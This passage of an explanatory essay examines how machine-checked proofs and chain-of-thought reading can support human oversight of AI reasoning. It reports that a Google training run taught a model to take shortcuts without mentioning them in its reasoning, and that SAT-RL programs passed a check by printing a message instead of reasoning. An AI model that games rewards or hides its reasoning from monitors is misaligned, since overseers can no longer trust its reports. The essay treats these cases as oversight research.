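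In Astra's model card, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Google DeepMind has made a similar admission about Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere had already published a joint paper that called monitorable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety, according to TNW (2026).

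A short chain of thought about a rule base is no longer a sign of shallow reasoning, because it may include only part of the model's reasoning. On PROLONG, GPT-5.5 beat chance at depth 20 with far too few tokens to write out every inference, and unwritten reasoning may partly explain this.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by printing the expected output instead of computing it.

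Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

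A comparable run supports the view that the penalty was responsible. In that run, the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The result is limited because the run was small and not part of any product. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so a monitor that read it would have caught most of them.

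This matters for training models to reason validly. Training that scores only the answer gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model reached it by a valid proof or an invented rule. Scoring the steps as well could help, but if the score covers the chain of thought, a model could learn to write valid steps while still guessing its answers, which would produce more proofs like the one in the second row of the table about Anne.

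Scoring the reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for the reasoning itself, their model's answers came to depend more on that reasoning. The results probably differ because the scores favored different things. Google's penalty discouraged the model from writing down something it kept doing.

A developer could avoid the problem by asking for the proof as a separate document and scoring only that. Even this may not fully protect the chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists using the same model to write both the reasoning and the graded output as one possible cause of lost monitorability.

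### Unwritten work inside a module

The written steps of a modular prover do seem to show what produced its answer. Selection-Inference can answer "true" only if one of its written conclusions matches the statement being tested, and only text passes from one call to the next. The steps are therefore necessary for the answer, however capable the language model is. In an end-to-end model, written steps are necessary only for problems it can't solve without them, and the range of such problems is shrinking.

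But the text records only what passes between the modules. If Selection-Inference's selection module, which sees the question, can look ahead as far as the models that Huang and colleagues trained, it can find the entire proof that Anne is kind before it picks its first premise. The text would show that it picked R1 and F1, but not why. A hint in the prompt could influence that choice without appearing in any written step. The answer would still depend on the written proof, but the proof would omit the hint's influence, as in the medical diagnoses.

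This hardly mattered with the models of 2022, because one call could do so little. Replacing them with current reasoning models would probably make a modular prover more accurate and its record less complete. If each module also wrote its own chain of thought, the overseer would have to interpret several instead of one.

A module's input also limits how much unwritten reasoning it can do. An inference module given only F1 and R1 has nothing to search, however capable it is, and LogicTree's forward selection cannot target "kind" without being given the question. Dividing the work into more calls without restricting their inputs would add little protection. None of the 2026 studies above tested a modular prover, so it is unknown how much unwritten reasoning its modules would do when their inputs allow it.

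### Answers that don't depend on faithfulness

Even if all these findings are correct, they matter very little to someone who relies on a proof checker, because a guess, a hint or an unwritten search doesn't affect whether the proof passes. If a teacher's opinion led the model to try to prove that Anne is kind, the three-step proof is still valid and its conclusion is still true.

A proof checker would also catch errors caused by a misleading hint. Suppose the prompt says a teacher thinks Anne is quiet, and the model agrees. To prove that Anne is quiet, the model would have to invent a fact or a rule, and the checker would reject that step whether or not the chain of thought mentioned the teacher.

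Answers of "unknown" are harder to check. If a hint leads the model to give up early on working out whether Anne is kind, it submits no proof, so the checker has nothing to reject. Asking the model to certify "unknown" with two solutions, one in which Anne is kind and one in which she is not, would expose the mistake, because she is kind in every solution to the facts and rules. Without such a certificate, the only evidence that the model searched properly is its own account of the search, which may not be faithful.

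## What a checked proof certifies and what that is worth to an overseer

If a proof checker works correctly and accepts a proof, the conclusion is true in every situation where the cited premises are true. The premises of Anne's proof are the formal versions of F1, F2, R1, R2 and R3, and its conclusion is Kind(Anne). The checker does not test whether these formulas mean the same as the English sentences, or whether Anne is in fact cold and big. An overseer who wants to act on the answer needs to know both.

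### A valid proof of a false claim

Suppose R4 read "only red people are quiet". This means that anybody quiet is red, or Quiet(x) → Red(x). Reversing such a rule is an easy mistake, and a language model that made it would write Red(x) → Quiet(x). The following proof would then be valid:

1. Anne is rough. (F1, R1)
2. Anne is red. (step 1, F2, R2)
3. Anne is quiet. (step 2, R4)

A proof checker would accept all three steps. But if the real Anne is red and talks constantly, the conclusion is false even though every English sentence in the rule base is true of her.

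Other mistranslations, such as "rough or big" in R2, leave the answer unchanged, which makes them harder to notice. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations written by language models. Of these, 260 (27%) gave the same solver verdict as a reference translation without being logically equivalent to it. The researchers tested equivalence with the solver Z3, as SAT-RL does. They left out translations that did not run, so the 27% is not an error rate for everyday use.

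An overseer can't tell these 260 from the rest by the verdict alone. Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to read a problem and its translation and estimate the chance that they match. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent translation, it scored the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a vote among five translations. The score can help people decide which translations to check first, but using it makes the system rely again on a neural network's judgment, which it was meant to avoid.

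### Errors in the reference formalizations

Singh and colleagues' labels depend on the reference translation being right. Relying on that would be risky for FOLIO, which several of the studies above used. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set by hand and found incorrect formalizations in 117, or 42.5%. *HyperLogic* cites this figure for FOLIO as a whole, although the audit did not cover the rest of the dataset.

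In 29 of the 117 entries, the formula was malformed, with unmatched brackets, for example. A program would catch most of those. In the other 88, the formula was well formed but had the wrong meaning. Some left out information that the sentence stated, and others applied "all" or "some" to the wrong part of it. A checker would accept any of these as a premise. Of the answers Z3 derived from FOLIO's original formulas, 18% disagreed with the dataset's labels.

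The reviewers judged 49 of the sentences (17.8%) ambiguous, meaning that several non-equivalent formulas were defensible. Both reviewers had studied logic, yet before discussing their differences they disagreed in 9.1% of cases about whether a formula was correct. GPT-4's formulas for another dataset, MALLS, were wrong about as often as FOLIO's. But the audit found no errors in 213 formulas from logic course exercises, which instructors had validated with an automatic tool, so high error rates are not inevitable.

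The errors in FOLIO had also made language models look worse at translation than they were. Gemma 4 31B's translations matched the original formulas 50.9% of the time and the corrected ones 74.2% of the time, or 82.7% without the ambiguous sentences. Even at 82.7%, if translation errors were independent, all five premises of Anne's proof would be right only 39% of the time. The solver pipelines' 98.7% on ProofWriter shows that sentences as simple as Anne's are much easier to translate, but few real policies are written that simply.

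Reviewers can save effort by starting with the formulas that a language model flags as wrong. Gemma flagged only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas, so most of its flags were worth following up. Brunello and colleagues calculate that to bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy, reviewers would have to check about a fifth of the entries if they followed Gemma's flags, and more than three quarters without them.

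*HyperLogic* used a method that doesn't depend on reading formulas. To find rules that are too strict, it removed one constraint at a time and examined the situations this newly allowed. Removing the faulty R2 from Anne's rule base, for example, would allow a situation in which somebody is big but neither rough nor red. The English text allows such a person, so R2 must be too strict. To find missing rules, it searched for situations that the formulas allowed but the text did not.

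Comparing several translations of the same text also helps. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that formalizes medical-device requirements repeatedly and uses disagreement among the results to expose hidden ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence because two independent translations can share a misreading, as *HyperLogic* warns.

### Checking each premise against its source

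A language model can also add a premise that has no basis in the text. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) limits this by barring the model from entering as a fact anything that the rules are meant to derive. Anne's rules derive that people are rough, red, kind or quiet, so the model could enter facts only about who is cold, big or green. It could not enter "Anne is kind" and have the solver return it as a conclusion.

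The system could still enter "Anne is green", which would prove that she is quiet. A second check therefore tests whether the source text supports each fact. In an experiment on contracts, the system first discarded questions on which two separate readings of the contract gave different answers. A language model then checked the facts for the remaining questions.

| Model | Wrong answers before the source check | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
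|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 252 | 63 | 51 |
| Seed | 128 | 8 | 14 |

With DeepSeek, the check removed a quarter of the remaining errors, but also nearly as many correct answers. With Seed, it withheld more correct answers than wrong ones. About 11% of the certified answers with DeepSeek and 12% with Seed were still wrong, even though a conventional program had done the deduction. Li and colleagues point out that the model that checks the facts can misread the text in the same way as the model that extracted them. They say that unless the source check is sound, a certificate guarantees only that the answer follows from the admitted premises.

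### False and missing premises

A premise can match its source exactly and still be false. If Anne has warmed up since F1 was recorded, the proof that she is kind remains valid but no longer establishes that she is. Amazon Web Services gives a more practical example in the documentation for its own checking service, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* A student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the formal policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may mark this as valid.

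The effect of a missing fact depends on whether the system treats a statement it can't prove as unknown (the open-world assumption) or false (the closed-world assumption). Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact can prevent a proof but can't make an existing one invalid, because adding a premise doesn't undo what already follows from the others. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact can reverse the answer. For example, if the system can prove that Anne is quiet only from the fact that she is green, and the rule base omits that fact, it will answer that she is not quiet.

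A missing exception is worse, because it makes a stated rule false. If red people are kind only when they have eaten, R3 as written is wrong, and a checker will still accept a proof that a hungry red person is kind. Premises can also contradict each other, as they did in some of the ProverQA translations, and contradictory premises can be used to prove anything. An overseer can rule out contradictions by asking for one complete description of who has which properties that makes all the premises true.

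### Certificates for "unknown"

Possible worlds can also replace a proof when the answer is "unknown". With the original R4, "green people are quiet", the certificate for Anne is the pair of worlds described earlier, which differ only in whether she is quiet. A program can confirm it with twelve tests, one for each of the six premises in each world. For rules without "not", the world in which she isn't quiet would alone also justify the closed-world answer "false", because it shows that "Anne is quiet" can't be derived.

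Hybrid Reasoning provides no such certificate. Canoğlu and Qara have it answer "uncertain" when Prover9 proves neither the statement nor its negation within a fixed time, so the answer may only mean that a proof would have taken longer. By contrast, *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026), which tests language models on the logic of necessity and possibility, never treats a failed proof as evidence that an argument is invalid. Every invalid argument in its core set comes with a small countermodel, a description of a case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, and a separate program has checked each one.

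Amazon's service does supply both worlds. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with a policy on park admission. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. At the normal senior rate, the visit costs $35.75 with tax, which is more than the senior has. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits at a discount, and using $15 of credits brings the total down to about $35.34, even though it reduces the senior discount.

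The service therefore reports that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy. It returns one scenario with credits, in which the visitor gets in, and one without, in which the visitor doesn't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer as valid. The two scenarios are more useful to someone reviewing the chatbot than the word "unknown" because they show that the answer depends on the credits.

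End-to-end reasoning models can now write countermodels themselves. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) gave ten models 300 invalid arguments in formal notation and used Z3 to check the countermodels they wrote. GPT-4o succeeded on 10.0%, although it scored 86.3% on a separate task of identifying which conclusions follow. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 98.7%. An answer of "unknown" needs two countermodels, one for the statement and one for its negation, but o3's score suggests that it could usually write both on problems of this size.

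These arguments had only three to five premises. Nobody seems to have asked models for such certificates on rule bases with thousands of rules, where wrong answers of "unknown" are most common. In richer logics, some statements that don't follow from the premises have only infinite counterexamples, which no model could list in full. Generated rule bases about a fixed set of people don't have this problem.

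### Amazon's policy checks

Amazon's service is the clearest example of proof checking in everyday use, and it works with rules that a company has already written down. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release. The service works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the company's policy into short passages and translates each into variables and rules.
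2. The company's experts can correct the result. They can read the rules in simple templated English, or write test questions and see whether the answers come out as they expect.
3. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, and by default they must all agree.
4. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises. If it does, the service returns the rules involved, so that anyone with a theorem prover can repeat the test.

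The second stage addresses the formalization problem better than most research systems do, because experts can review a policy once and then use it for thousands of answers. But this stage is optional, and each new answer still has to be translated.

The release announcement claimed "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised 99%. An and colleagues' own evaluation shows how much such a figure depends on what is measured. Their main measure, soundness, is the share of all decisions that are not mistaken approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. On a set of policy questions called ConditionalQA-logic, the service scored 99.4% for soundness but 42.4% for ordinary accuracy, because it declined to approve most of the correct answers.

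The table compares it with language models that judged the same answers directly.

| Method | Answers approved | Approved by mistake | Mistakes among approvals (%) | Correct answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6 | 14.9 |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8 | 28.0 |
| Three language-model judges agree | 396 | 30 | 7.6 | 32.4 |
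| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3 | 55.0 |

Of the 179 answers the service approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% of those approved by Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone. With so few approvals, that difference could easily be due to chance. Sonnet also approved nearly four times as many correct answers. Solvers rarely make deductive errors, so the service's ten mistaken approvals probably came from errors in translation or in the test set.

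On this evidence, formal checking did not make an individual approval much more trustworthy than a good model's opinion. It did provide a record of which rules supported each approval, which a bank or an insurer may have to keep in any case. But somebody has to deal with the 85% of correct answers that the service did not approve. No evaluation from outside Amazon appears to exist. *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, which measured translation errors, comes mostly from researchers at AWS, so the company is clearly aware of the problem.

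### Oversight where nobody has written the rules

People who oversee an AI system that plans a drug trial or manages a computer network have no list of premises to start from, but several proposals would bring something like a proof into their work.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, argue for judging AI systems by steps that people can understand, not just by their results. Results may take years to arrive or be hard to assess, and a system trained on a measurable result may learn to score well on that measure without producing the benefit people wanted. This argument supports visible steps even where a single model gives more right answers. It does not require a formal proof or a modular prover, since a person can also review the steps of a single model's plan.

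*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something more ambitious: combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. In terms of Anne's example, the world model supplies the facts and rules, and the specification is the statement to prove. The weakness is the same as before but much greater, because the premises now have to describe how patients or computer networks behave.

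Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave up formal guarantees in favor of readability. They trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check, and people working under time pressure also became better at judging the solutions. This is encouraging for problems that can't be put into formal logic. But it only makes readers more likely to notice an error, whereas a proof checker rejects every invalid step.

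One objection to relying on proofs is that many important claims are hard to formalize. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checking programs. In its examples, a rule that refunds for canceled orders must go to the original payment source is easy to encode, but "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" are not. A claim that a treatment is in a patient's interest looks more like the last two. An overseer can have a program check the precise rules and judge the rest directly, but only if it is clear where the checked part ends. The student with the fake doctor's note would pass because that boundary is unclear.

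Nobody would read a PROLONG proof that uses 2,400 rules, but with a proof checker, a person needs to read only the conclusion and the premises. That is still a lot of reading when there are thousands of premises, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often they will be reused. Reviewing a refund policy is worthwhile because the policy applies to many customers, whereas reviewing a new set of premises for every question could take longer than answering the question.

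The hardest problem is harm that the specification does not mention. A proof that an agent sent every refund to the right account does not show that it kept customers' addresses private, unless the specification includes a rule about addresses. Training can make such gaps worse, because a model learns whatever passes the check. A person who read the SAT-RL programs that only imported Z3 and printed a message would have seen the problem at once, which is a reason to keep people involved even when the formal check is sound.

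### How people use explanations

Proofs help human oversight only if people with access to them catch more errors, or catch them faster. Recent studies of other kinds of explanation give mixed results. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), several experiments have found that explanations from an AI system make people more likely to agree with it whether or not it is right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that a language model had drawn from a document. Explanations written by a language model saved them time compared with reading the whole document, but led them to miss more wrong answers. Showing them relevant passages from the document also saved time and was a better compromise between speed and accuracy.

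*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports the same conclusion. With an AI assistant's help, people judged factual claims on which a model had low confidence. When they saw only the assistant's evidence, not its verdict, their accuracy on claims the assistant had judged correctly rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. On claims it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64.0%, no worse than the 61.5% they scored without help. Compared with seeing only the evidence, seeing the verdict raised accuracy when the verdict was right and lowered it when the verdict was wrong.

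Breaking up the task may also protect people from following a wrong answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers helped people on questions the model got right and made no real difference on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. This somewhat supports Stuhlmüller and Byun's emphasis on steps.

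Lists of steps can mislead too, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with twelve people, on an agent that browses the web and logs each action. In the first, participants supervised the agent while it calculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, and participants found the log long and repetitive.

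The second study compared three summaries of the log. A flowchart of the agent's process was the worst for finding errors, and a summary organized around what the task required was the best. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the third study, a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. People who missed an error were also more confident in the wrong answer than before.

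Unlike all these explanations, a checked proof cannot contain an invalid step. The reader only has to judge whether the premises are true and correctly translated, which is more like reviewing evidence than following an argument. That may be an advantage, since people did much better with evidence than with verdicts. But the word "proved" could also make readers less careful about the premises, much as the better interface made people more confident in wrong answers.

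None of these studies gave people a machine-checked proof, so we do not know which effect would be stronger. Researchers could plant translation errors, such as the reversed R4, in proofs that a checker accepts. They could then compare how many errors people find when they see each formula next to its source sentence, only the formulas, or only the conclusion and a statement that a program has verified it.
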